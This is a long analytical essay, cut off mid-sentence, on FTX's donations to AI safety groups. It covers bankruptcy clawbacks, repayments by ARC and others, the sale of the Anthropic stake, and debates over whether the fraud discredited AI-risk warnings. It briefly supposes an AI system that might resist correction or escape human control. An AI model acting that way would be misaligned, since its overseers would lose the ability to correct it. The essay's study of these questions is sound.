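One of the largest payments became widely known only a year later. On 25 October 2023 the managers of the bankrupt firm asked a Delaware court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that, according to the motion, FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the centre in 2022. That is more than Ought received and five times the grant to the Alignment Research Center.

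The payments ran from May to September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. FTX's managers wanted documents about the payments and any contracts behind them, and complained that the centre had rejected their request for information. Such a subpoena helps an estate decide whether it has a claim, but it is not a lawsuit for the money and doesn't imply that the centre knew of the fraud.

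The New York Times named several much smaller recipients but not this one. If its count missed the payment, the AI grants would total about $36.5 million, and their share of all FTX's AI money would rise only from 6% to 7%.

The timing of the court filing mattered more than the sum, because it came five months after the centre published its May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Anyone who wanted to connect that warning with FTX could now cite the filing. It is not evidence that FTX shaped the statement, which appeared six months after the firm filed for bankruptcy. The centre also had other funding, including a $5.16 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for its general costs.

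### Why a gift is easier to claw back than an investment

When a firm goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate, meaning what is left of the firm, try to collect as much as possible for its creditors. They can sell what the firm still owns, and they can use a clawback to demand the return of certain payments it made before it failed.

American law generally allows a bankrupt firm's estate to recover payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the firm made them to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent at the time and received too little in return. A recipient who knew nothing of any fraud may still have to return the money. The usual defence is that the recipient acted in good faith and gave the firm something of value, and it protects the recipient only up to that value. The Future Fund opened nine months before FTX failed, so all its grants fell within the two years.

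This rule is hard on charities. Suppose an insolvent firm gives a laboratory $1 million for safety research. The research may be excellent, but the firm receives nothing that its creditors could sell, so they are $1 million worse off. If the firm had bought $1 million of shares in an AI company at a fair price, its creditors would own those shares. The estate would have little reason to sue unless the firm had overpaid. If the shares had been worth only $600,000 on the day of purchase, the estate could try to recover the other $400,000.

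Jason Lilien, a lawyer who specialises in charities, told the New York Times in December 2022 that charities are vulnerable when a donor goes bankrupt. He said companies that have taken an investment may be in a somewhat stronger position but are not immune. The law could therefore be harsher on a student with a stipend than on Anthropic. But an estate has little to gain from suing over a small stipend, because its lawyers may charge more than they recover.

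FTX's new managers warned that if a recipient gave the money to another charity, they could still seek it from the original recipient.

### Broken promises and repayments

Many grantees had a more immediate problem, because they would not receive the rest of their money. The Future Fund had no endowment to keep paying grants after the donor's fortune disappeared. When the New York Times asked Bankman-Fried about this in October 2022, he called his giving "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" and said he was not liquid enough to set up an endowment, according to Inside Philanthropy. The fund could therefore keep its promises only while FTX could pay. After the fund's team resigned, nobody inside was left to argue for the grants.

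Some university researchers had lost money they were counting on, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to a 2023 Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. At least 20 researchers at top universities had been awarded more than $100,000 each, and university projects had received over $13 million in total. These figures cover all the subjects the fund supported, so only part of the damage was to AI research.

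No other donor could easily fill the gap that winter. Inside Philanthropy reported that the Future Fund had been expected to supply as much as 40% of effective altruism's longtermist grants in 2022. On 10 November, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments until it understood the situation. It also had less money to draw on, because the fortune of its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had fallen from $21 billion to $12 billion in a year as Meta's share price dropped.

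The pause did not last. In 2023, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, and another fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. Each matched or exceeded what the Future Fund had promised for AI. AI safety research survived the loss of FTX's grants, although some researchers may not have found another funder. The field had also lost a donor with much larger plans.

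The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, decided early to return its $1.25 million from FTX. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside until it could see how to return it, and reported in 2024 that it had paid it to the FTX estate, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC called the decision particularly straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to replace it. It thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

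Effective altruists argued about that harder case. In the comments on *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a post from the blog Aceso Under Glass, one participant distinguished between individuals and charities. Someone who took a grant and worked for a year had given up the chance to earn money elsewhere, so making her repay it would leave her worse off than if she had never heard of FTX. A cancer charity that spent a fraudster's $500,000 on cancer research had done more of what it exists to do. On this view, the charity has a weaker excuse for keeping the money. But it may no longer have the money, and would then have to repay creditors out of donations that other people gave for research.

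Other organisations returned all their FTX money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, announced a settlement under which it gave up all its FTX funds. The American arm of Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay a much larger sum. *Habryka's quick takes* highlights a court motion that put the amount at $22.5 million, equal to everything the American arm had received from FTX in 2022. This money was mostly for the effective altruism movement in general, not for AI safety. AI safety groups were in much the same position as others who had accepted FTX's money. Stanford University, for example, also decided to return its FTX gifts, as Fortune (2023) reported after the FTX estate sued Bankman-Fried's parents, who had taught at Stanford's law school. The lawsuit put those gifts at about $5.5 million, and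 Stanford said they were largely for pandemic research.

Lightcone, which Habryka runs, had difficulty settling with the estate. The cryptocurrency news site Protos reported that the estate was demanding $5 million, which it claimed had helped to buy a former hotel in Berkeley where Lightcone holds conferences. Lightcone denied that it had $5 million of FTX money. It said it had received about $4 million in grants and had spent nearly all of it by the time of the bankruptcy, mainly on its offices and websites. It also said it had offered a large part of its remaining assets, and that the estate had refused without proposing another figure. ARC had described this situation as morally more complex, and the law made it more difficult still because the estate could demand money that had already been spent.

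For most grantees the threat ended in November 2024. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a notice on the movement's forum, explained that a letter demanding repayment did not extend that deadline. Only recipients whom the estate had already sued, or who had signed an agreement to extend it, were still at risk.

Later accounts sometimes get these repayments wrong. In September 2026, Protos' *Amazon's $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* stated that ARC had renamed itself METR in 2023 and that METR had returned the $1.25 million. METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, is a separate organisation that grew out of a team at ARC, as the article later acknowledges. ARC still exists under its old name and says it returned the money itself. The error is small, but it matters to critics who question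 METR's independence, because it names METR as the recipient of a grant made to its parent organisation.

### The Anthropic shares

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic and kept the shares, so its bankruptcy estate could recover the money by selling them.

HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* is the most detailed account of the investment and dates from November 2026, when Anthropic was about to go public. It reports that Bankman-Fried bought 13.5% of the company in late 2021 and that Anthropic announced the investment in April 2022. Protos puts the purchase itself in April 2022. The simplest explanation is that Protos mistook the announcement date for the purchase date. Late 2021 is therefore more likely, but not certain, because HeadTopics is an aggregator that compiles its articles from other outlets' reports, partly with AI.

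If 13.5% of Anthropic cost $500 million, the company was worth about $3.7 billion at the time. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The profit of about $840 million was 28 times what the Future Fund had earmarked for AI grants. FTX's AI spending as a whole therefore returned a large gain to its creditors, even if they recovered none of the grants. The proceeds would have covered about a sixth of the $8 billion shortfall in customers' accounts.

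Bankman-Fried's petition to the Supreme Court cites the Anthropic investment to support his claim that FTX could have repaid everyone. Judge Kaplan had already answered that argument by comparing him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins. Whether Bankman-Fried had any right to make the investment doesn't depend on how good it was. FTX's customers would have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take that risk.

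The much larger figure of $35 billion is what the shares would have been worth if the estate had kept them and the public offering had valued Anthropic at the expected $1.4 trillion. It represents 2.5% of the company, because FTX's original 13.5% stake would have shrunk as Anthropic issued new shares to later investors.

Some customers had wanted the estate to wait. Sunil Kavuri, who lost money in FTX and testified at Bankman-Fried's sentencing, said he had foreseen that the Anthropic shares would become one of FTX's most valuable assets. He was right, and by selling in 2024 the estate gave up about 96% of their later value. But John Ray, who managed the bankruptcy, had to repay people who had been locked out of their savings since November 2022. Keeping more than a billion dollars in one young AI company would have put their money at risk again, and he had no way of knowing that the shares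 would rise so much.

Bankman-Fried would have had little chance of collecting money from the sale, though HeadTopics presents it as a windfall he missed. He had bought the Anthropic shares with money he took from customers, whose claims came before his. By phone from prison, he said he had chosen the company because it seemed far more committed than other major companies to making AI help society.

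## The view that a fraud discredited a sound warning

AI safety groups could return FTX's money but would still be associated with a man convicted of fraud. Bankman-Fried's theft from his customers has no bearing on whether a future AI system will have goals its developers didn't intend. If people worry less about AI because of him, they are making a mistake, and those who think the danger is real believe that mistake could be very harmful.

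### The case for this view

The idea that a fraud would damage effective altruism predates FTX's collapse. A Carleton University series on philanthropy quotes a warning, written before the collapse, that a legal or ethical scandal around Bankman-Fried would "inevitably" damage the movement as well. MacAskill and Ord had also told effective altruists not to excuse present harm for the sake of a greater good later, partly because, as Kahn noted, the bad publicity would hurt the larger cause more than the harm could help it.

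The press reported damage to effective altruism almost at once. Axios' *The hit to effective altruism* (2022), published eight days after the bankruptcy, reported that other believers were reconsidering their views because of what they had learned about Bankman-Fried. Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist* said he had tarnished the whole movement, and quoted Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and effective altruist, on the need to "be very clear that fraud is not something that we ever support". Both articles are about the movement's reputation, and neither measured what anyone thought about AI.

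AI safety was more vulnerable to a donor's disgrace than most fields would have been. Kahn pointed out that a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and several of the billionaires who funded them, were effective altruists or shared the movement's beliefs about AI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of the field's organisations and their staff, estimates that only about 400 people worked on AI safety full-time in 2022. If a fraudster had funded some climate scientists, reporters could have called thousands of others who had never heard of him, but there were far fewer AI safety researchers with no links to effective altruism.

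Some effective altruists thought the scandal had made the world more dangerous. On the movement's forum, an advocate of urgent action on AI argued that if advanced AI was coming soon, FTX had probably increased existential risk by setting back the reputation of effective altruism and longtermism. An example with invented numbers shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose that AI carries a 3% risk of human extinction, that strict regulation would lower this to 2%, and that the scandal reduces the chance of such regulation from 50% to 45%. The overall risk then rises by

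5% × 1 percentage point = 0.05 percentage points,

and with 8 billion people alive, that costs

8,000,000,000 × 0.0005 = 4,000,000 lives in expectation.

On these numbers, the damage to public debate would be far worse than the theft. But this conclusion depends entirely on the drop from 50% to 45%. If the scandal had no effect on regulation, the loss is zero, however dangerous AI may be.

One reply is that sensible people don't change their minds about a policy because a prominent politician who supported it was involved in a scandal. People should reason this way. Those who think the FTX fraud discredited the warning about AI agree, but they complain that many people don't reason this way.

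### Four ways the scandal could have done damage

"Taint" can mean several different things, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

A bad first impression can affect how people interpret what they learn later. Someone who first read about AI risk as a crypto fraudster's strange hobby might have taken the scientists' statement of May 2023 as more of the same. If so, people who first heard the argument through FTX should have remained more sceptical than similar people who first heard it a few months later through ChatGPT. This could only have happened to people new to the subject, and most of the early explainers gave them very little about AI on which to base an impression.

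A loss of trust in the messengers can also affect people who already knew the argument. Few readers can check a claim about machines that don't exist yet, such as a 15% chance of catastrophe, so they have to judge it partly by who is making it. If the fraud caused such a loss of trust, a warning from a well-known effective altruist would have lost force after November 2022, while the same warning from a computer scientist with no ties to the movement would not have.

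In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under the names of trusted or distrusted sources. Articles under trusted names changed more minds at first, but a month later the difference had largely disappeared. The students had read complete articles, so they still had the content once they stopped thinking about the source. The damage from FTX was less likely to fade as people forgot where they had heard about AI risk, because most readers of the coverage had learned who feared AI without learning why, and so had little to persuade them later.

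People may also come to associate AI risk with fraud without drawing any conclusion about the people who warn of it. A reader can know that Bankman-Fried's crimes are irrelevant and still feel that "AI safety" is somehow dubious. That feeling would hurt everyone who speaks on the subject, including scientists who took no money from FTX. It should weaken as people encounter the subject in other settings, and there were many of those after ChatGPT's release.

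Finally, potential allies may avoid AI safety groups. A minister can believe a group's warning and trust its staff but still refuse to meet them because of how a photograph might look. This can happen even if public opinion hasn't changed, as long as the minister fears that it has. Politicians and donors are more likely than newspaper readers to remember the scandal years later, because their own reputations depend on whom they work with. If this effect was strong, we would expect donors to have moved their money elsewhere, governments to have avoided the field, and organisations to have stopped mentioning their ties to effective altruism.

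How to repair the damage depends on its cause. If people distrust effective altruists, having others give the warning would help. It would help much less if people associate AI risk itself with fraud, because they would make that association whoever spoke.

An experiment could separate some of these effects. Researchers would give the same short warning about AI to four randomly chosen groups of readers. The first group would learn that FTX had funded the author, the second that an ordinary foundation had funded her, and the third nothing about her funding. The second group is needed because some people distrust anyone with a rich donor. The fourth would read the warning under the name of a scientist with no connection to FTX, next to a news item about the fraud. If only the first group discounted the warning, the cause would be distrust of the messenger. If the fourth group did so too, a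 looser association between AI risk and the fraud would be contributing. The researchers would ask separately whether readers trust the author, how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they want governments to do, because someone could distrust the author and still want strict rules for AI companies.

### Did AI safety lose money?

The behaviour of donors and recruits is easier to examine than the thoughts of readers. In November 2022, Kahn wrote that if effective altruism fell into disrepute or collapsed, there could be a lot less money for AI safety, and disillusionment might keep talented students out of the field.

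The forecast about money combines the loss of the Future Fund's grants with the scandal's possible effect on other donors. FTX's failure would have ended the grants whatever anybody thought of AI safety, even if Bankman-Fried had been honest and gone broke. Only the behaviour of other donors can show whether the scandal put people off.

Two sources give figures for those donors. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* adds up grants from the main funders' databases and covers the years to 2024. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), gives its own totals for technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people for the field, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

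| Year | Open Philanthropy, outside count | Survival and Flourishing Fund, outside count | Coefficient Giving's own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $46 million | About $30 million | Not given |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | $13.2 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | Not given | Not given | $351 million |
| 2026 | Not given | Not given | On track for over $1 billion |

The outside count and the funder's own count for 2024 differ so much that joining them into one series would falsely show a sudden rise in giving. Grants that the funder doesn't publish may explain some of the gap. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 list of donors, also relies on Coefficient Giving's public grants and gives no total for the unpublished ones.

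Funding in 2023 and 2024 offers some support for the taint view. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $76 million in 2023 and $77 million in 2024, because Tallinn's fund cut its giving by more than half and cancelled out Open Philanthropy's increase. One might have expected a rise, since ChatGPT had made AI front-page news and hundreds of scientists had signed public warnings. One reader of the *Overview* had projected $80 million from Open Philanthropy and $20 million from Tallinn for 2024, and both gave less.

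This is weak evidence, however. Open Philanthropy often pays for several years of work with one large grant, so its totals vary widely from year to year. A donor may also give less for reasons unrelated to FTX, such as a fall in the value of his investments.

Funding has grown quickly since then. Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments in 2025 and expects to commit about three times as much again in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. That is 11 times the roughly $32 million that the *Overview* estimates the Future Fund gave to AI safety from February to August 2022.

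A sceptic could object that this money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who had supported effective altruism for years before FTX existed. Their loyalty is weak evidence about people who considered donating in 2022 and decided against it. There is some evidence about newer donors, though. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, more than twice as much as the year before. That sum covers all its causes, so only part went to AI. Longview, which helps donors give to work on catastrophic risks, directed over $50 million in 2025, including money for nuclear policy, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

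At least some donors were therefore still willing to give through organisations close to effective altruism three years after the fraud. Inside Philanthropy's *Six Reasons Why Effective Altruism Isn't Going Anywhere* (2023) had made a similar argument a year after the bankruptcy. It noted that the movement's supporters included thousands of donors with modest means, and that some of the richest people in the world were drawn to its ideas without identifying with it the way Bankman-Fried had.

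The forecast that funding would fall had proved wrong by 2025 at the latest, but funding might have grown even faster without the scandal. AI systems improved enormously over the same years, which gave donors a new reason to fund safety work and could have hidden a considerable loss of goodwill. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions, credits ChatGPT for the growth of AI governance (work on the rules and institutions that control AI). It reports that governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But ChatGPT only came out in late 2022, so these two figures can't show how much of the growth it caused.

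### Did talented people stay away?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is the best available test of Kahn's forecast about talent. Its estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 2 times |
| Governance, advocacy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 | 5 times |
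| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75 times |

Technical research also grew faster than expected. In 2022 the same author fitted a curve to the field's past growth that predicted 484 full-time technical staff in 2025. The detailed list for that year has 620, 28% more. The newer list may include organisations that the older one missed, so better counting could explain part of the difference. Even so, if the field had become an embarrassment to work in, staffing should have fallen below its earlier trend rather than risen above it.

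Much of the growth took place at organisations founded in 2023 or later, after FTX failed. They account for about 240 of the 620 technical staff. Governments also took up the subject, despite the prediction that officials would keep their distance. The list shows 75 technical and non-technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American government's centre for AI standards. All three opened after the bankruptcy, and their 135 people make up nearly a fifth of the field's growth since 2022. Governments may still have avoided particular groups with FTX connections.

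The numbers are rough. The author searched for organisations with an AI research tool and estimated their staff from their websites. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It also includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the most advanced AI. Another commenter thought the total was too low, because many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the name.

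The second objection is especially relevant here. If the scandal had made "AI safety" a bad label, some researchers would have continued the same work under another name. The count would miss them and exaggerate the damage, yet it still rose rapidly. The analysis also found that the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as their field on their Google Scholar profiles rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so several hundred were evidently happy to be associated with this one. But "AI governance" is a broad term, and someone can use it without any interest in human extinction.

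These figures do not count students who never applied. Kahn was worried about people who were at university in 2022, and a promising student who was put off might have gone into finance or medicine instead. A count of staff would also not show whether the field had replaced her with someone less able. The evidence rules out a general flight from AI safety, but the field could still have lost some of the best candidates, particularly among those who would have come through effective altruism.

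### Should AI safety separate itself from effective altruism?

If the connection with effective altruism caused the damage, the obvious remedy is to end that connection. The writer Erik Hoel went further and suggested that the name itself might almost vanish within ten years. If it did, he wrote in a passage that appears in Carleton University's *What can the philanthropic sector take from the downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, Bankman-Fried would be the reason. That period ends in 2032, but in October 2026 AFP still thought the term important enough to explain to its readers.

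AI risk should be separated from effective altruism partly because people can worry about AI without accepting the movement's ideas or longtermism. An engineer who thinks a powerful system might resist correction shouldn't also have to defend earning to give. Separation would also limit the damage from any future scandal, and it might attract people who dislike the movement but agree about the danger.

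The field's history gives this argument some force. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern work on alignment, which tries to make AI act in accordance with human values, back to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many prominent researchers credit his writing, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with shaping their choices, which an outsider may well find odd. But the work has since become much more technical. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* classified events in the field's history and found that foundations and strategy made up 67% of them in 2005–2013 and only 6% in 2024–2026, while technical work rose to about 60%. Researchers who test today's systems for dangerous behaviour can explain their work without mentioning philosophy.

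Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers, has already spread beyond AI safety. The same history, which traces the technique to AI safety, estimates that the number of papers on it grew from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because ordinary AI developers had adopted it. Most of them had no reason to care what effective altruists thought or what Bankman-Fried had done. But only research that is useful to companies can spread this way. A proposal to slow down the most advanced AI has no commercial customers, so it still depends on people who find the warning convincing.

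Separation from effective altruism has practical drawbacks. Kahn reported that the movement persuaded many students at leading universities to work on AI safety. Its donors also still provide much of the money. A group that cut these connections would lose people and funding. If it kept them and only dropped the name, it would be concealing connections that reporters could easily discover.

Critics have accused Anthropic of not being consistently candid about its ties to effective altruism. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a post on the movement's forum, lists these ties. Many of the company's early and senior employees are effective altruists or used to work for the movement's organisations, according to the post, and Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were all early investors. The company may have good reasons for not using the label, since an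 employee can agree with some of the movement's ideas without belonging to it. But a company that asks the public to trust its judgement about a dangerous technology risks losing that trust if people think it is hiding where its ideas and money came from.

Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it dropped the name Open Philanthropy to reflect its growing number of donors. The old name didn't mention effective altruism either, so the change did little to separate the funder from the movement.

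A researcher can also be open about the connection without making her case depend on it. She can say who pays her, condemn the fraud as Hubinger did, and then explain why she thinks an AI system might escape human control. That won't satisfy people who distrust anything connected to the movement, but it gives others the argument that most of the FTX coverage left out.

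## The view that the scandal gave good reason for doubt

Some people lost trust in effective altruists after FTX collapsed in November 2022 because they thought the collapse had exposed poor judgement, unaccountable power, misplaced priorities or a dangerous moral theory. Those were better reasons than guilt by association, and if any of them was correct, losing some trust was a sensible response to the evidence.

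### Failing to see the danger to the Future Fund

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in a blog post, *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, "even though they were as close to it as one could possibly be". He was therefore sceptical that they could predict existential risks more generally, since these involve far more complex systems and are much further off.

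How much this failure should count against the fund's staff depends on how hard it was to foresee. Take a reader who starts with even odds that they are good judges of distant dangers, and suppose that even good judges had only a 10% chance of foreseeing the collapse, against 5% for poor ones. Since the staff missed it, the chance that they are good judges falls from 50% to

90 ÷ (90 + 95) = 49%.

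Now suppose the collapse was easy to foresee, and good judges had an 80% chance of doing so against 20% for poor ones. Then it falls to

20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 20%.

Professional investors missed the danger too, which suggests it was hard to see. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital backed Bankman-Fried and promoted his unassuming image, and the collapse cost a Canadian pension fund $95 million, as Vice reported. Investors like these employ people to examine companies' finances, whereas the Future Fund hired its staff to judge grants.

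That is a good excuse for missing the fraud, but the fund could have failed without any fraud, because it had no endowment and depended on a few people at one group of crypto firms. People whose job was to think about unlikely disasters might have been expected to ask for money in the bank before they promised $160 million to others.

Some effective altruists had also raised alarms about Bankman-Fried himself years before the bankruptcy, as the philosopher Alice Crary points out in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Radical Philosophy, 2023). She cites a Semafor report that an effective altruism group debated his ethics in 2018. The movement therefore failed partly because it did not act on a warning, which is arguably a worse sign in people who ask others to act on their own warnings.

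Cowen's argument has less force against the case for worrying about AI, because a reader can examine the four steps in that case without trusting the people who wrote them. Cowen's doubt does apply to the 15% estimate, which rests on Beckstead's judgement. But a poor forecaster may also have underestimated the danger.

Cowen thought many of the real sources of existential risk come down to hubris and human frailty, and he preferred investing in talent and good institutions to fine-tuning predictions. He didn't conclude that people should ignore the risk. Someone who fears that overconfident companies will build AI carelessly could agree with him.

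### Who chooses the priorities?

Luke Kemp, who has studied existential risk at the University of Cambridge, objected that a few unelected philosophers and billionaires were setting priorities for everyone. In his view, decisions about which catastrophes to prepare for affect everybody, so the people who make them should answer to the public, and the Future Fund's donors and staff did not. This objection is compatible with thinking that human extinction deserves study, as Kemp evidently does.

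The fund's grants support this view. By Crary's account, it committed about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview and about $7 million to fellowships, prizes and similar projects at organisations affiliated with MacAskill, who was on the fund's team. The total of $36 million is over a fifth of the $160 million that the fund had promised by September 2022, and more than it had earmarked for AI. MacAskill had a conflict of interest even if every grant was good.

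Crary makes the same complaint about large foundations in general. Their tax exemptions reduce the public revenue that voters have a say in spending, and the foundations face few democratic controls. Wenar (2024), a philosopher, thought that philosophers had captured billionaires, who then captured the philosophers. In his account, Bankman-Fried had to face accountability but the philosophers did not.

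Defenders of private giving can reply that every foundation chooses its own causes, that donors are useful precisely when they pay for things voters neglect, and that nobody else had to adopt the Future Fund's priorities. This defence is reasonable for a donor who spends his own money, but it does not cover Bankman-Fried, who was spending his customers' money.

Another reply is that the public wants some of the same things. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* (Vesely and Kim, 2024) reported two studies in Germany and Spain, in which most of the 2,864 participants supported strict oversight of the safety of commercial AI research. But the safety concerns it listed were misinformation, loss of privacy, lost jobs and criminal misuse, so the result doesn't show that Germans and Spaniards would have put extinction first. Elected politicians have since taken up human extinction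 as well. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister asked how economists should think about it, and warned that expected-value calculations become harder to apply when nobody can specify the probabilities.

The Future Fund itself had warned in its prize announcement that AI could concentrate power, and many experts share that fear. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, 23.5% put the centralisation of power among their three most worrying AI risks for the five years to 2030. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

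Kemp's objection is therefore a good reason to want public institutions involved in decisions about AI, but not a reason to think AI is safe. If the danger is real, the objection becomes more serious, because who controls the response matters more.

### Does fear of extinction distract from present harm?

Gebru had a long-standing quarrel with AI companies when she wrote her essay for Wired. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused a demand to take her name off a paper about large language models. According to Time, Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

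Gebru mainly argued that funding shapes AI research. Wealthy donors fear an AI apocalypse, so they fund research that they hope will make AGI beneficial, and researchers go where the funding is. Some of the organisations they join build ever larger language models in the name of safety, and others race to keep up. Meanwhile, she argued, the models spread abuse and disinformation, which harm people in marginalised groups most.

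One of Gebru's examples was Galactica, a language model that Meta withdrew from public use after three days because researchers got it to produce antisemitic text and an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass. But Meta had commercial reasons to build such a model, and Gebru didn't show that effective altruists were involved. FTX is a better example, since most of its AI money went to Anthropic. However, anyone who fears extinction has at least as much reason as Gebru to oppose an AI race. Her argument counts against paying safety-minded people to build powerful systems, and a person can accept it and still believe every step of the argument about AI risk.

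The more common complaint is that talk of AI existential risk distracts from present harms. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI companies of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios. In 2023, the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them.

This complaint holds only if talk of extinction causes some change, such as more hype or more influence for technology executives, and that change draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds both claims doubtful. The release of ChatGPT explains the growth of investment in AI more simply than warnings of extinction do. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could be a distraction, as could warnings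 that are very abstract, deal only with systems that don't exist and explicitly play down current harms. The FTX explainers were abstract about AI, but most used poverty, malaria or climate change to make the fear of AI look frivolous, so they are unlikely to have distracted anybody from those problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments in 2024. There were 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style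 of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi reported no figure for that measure.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
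|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

The headlines made people take existential danger more seriously. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have gone down, but most went up slightly. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.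 Participants were more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Extinction may simply attract less public attention than other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when a message is about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims more broadly that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry about others too.

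These ratings didn't require participants to choose between harms, though. Somebody filling in a survey can give every harm a nine, but a regulator with twenty staff has to decide what to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals, but leaves open whether it affects institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

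In 2023, institutions gave attention to both existential risk and present harms. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The American executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. There is no sign of a general collapse in funding for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised its support from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. The institute might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

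Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* was sceptical about superintelligence but argued that work on present problems could also reduce longer-term risks. It said a flawed and not very intelligent system in control of nuclear weapons was more likely to kill millions than a brilliant one. Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons makes sense on either view. It would not stop a system from gaining power by other means, so someone who accepts the four-step argument would want further precautions.

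### Longtermism as a licence for harm

The most serious charge was that Bankman-Fried's beliefs helped cause the fraud. Torres argued that longtermism combines a utopia with the idea that the end justifies the means. If the future could contain an astronomical number of happy people, almost any crime that makes that future more likely can seem justified. A believer might have decided that a little fraud was acceptable. In Vice, Ongweso called the collapse "the logical conclusion of this sort of thinking".

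Torres borrowed an example from Olle Häggström, who is generally sympathetic to longtermism. The head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows where he is. Should the president destroy Germany? The attack would kill about 83 million people. In the donor example, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk was worth 8,000 lives, or 10 million with future people included, so the attack would be monstrous even as arithmetic. The sum begins to favour it once the future holds more than

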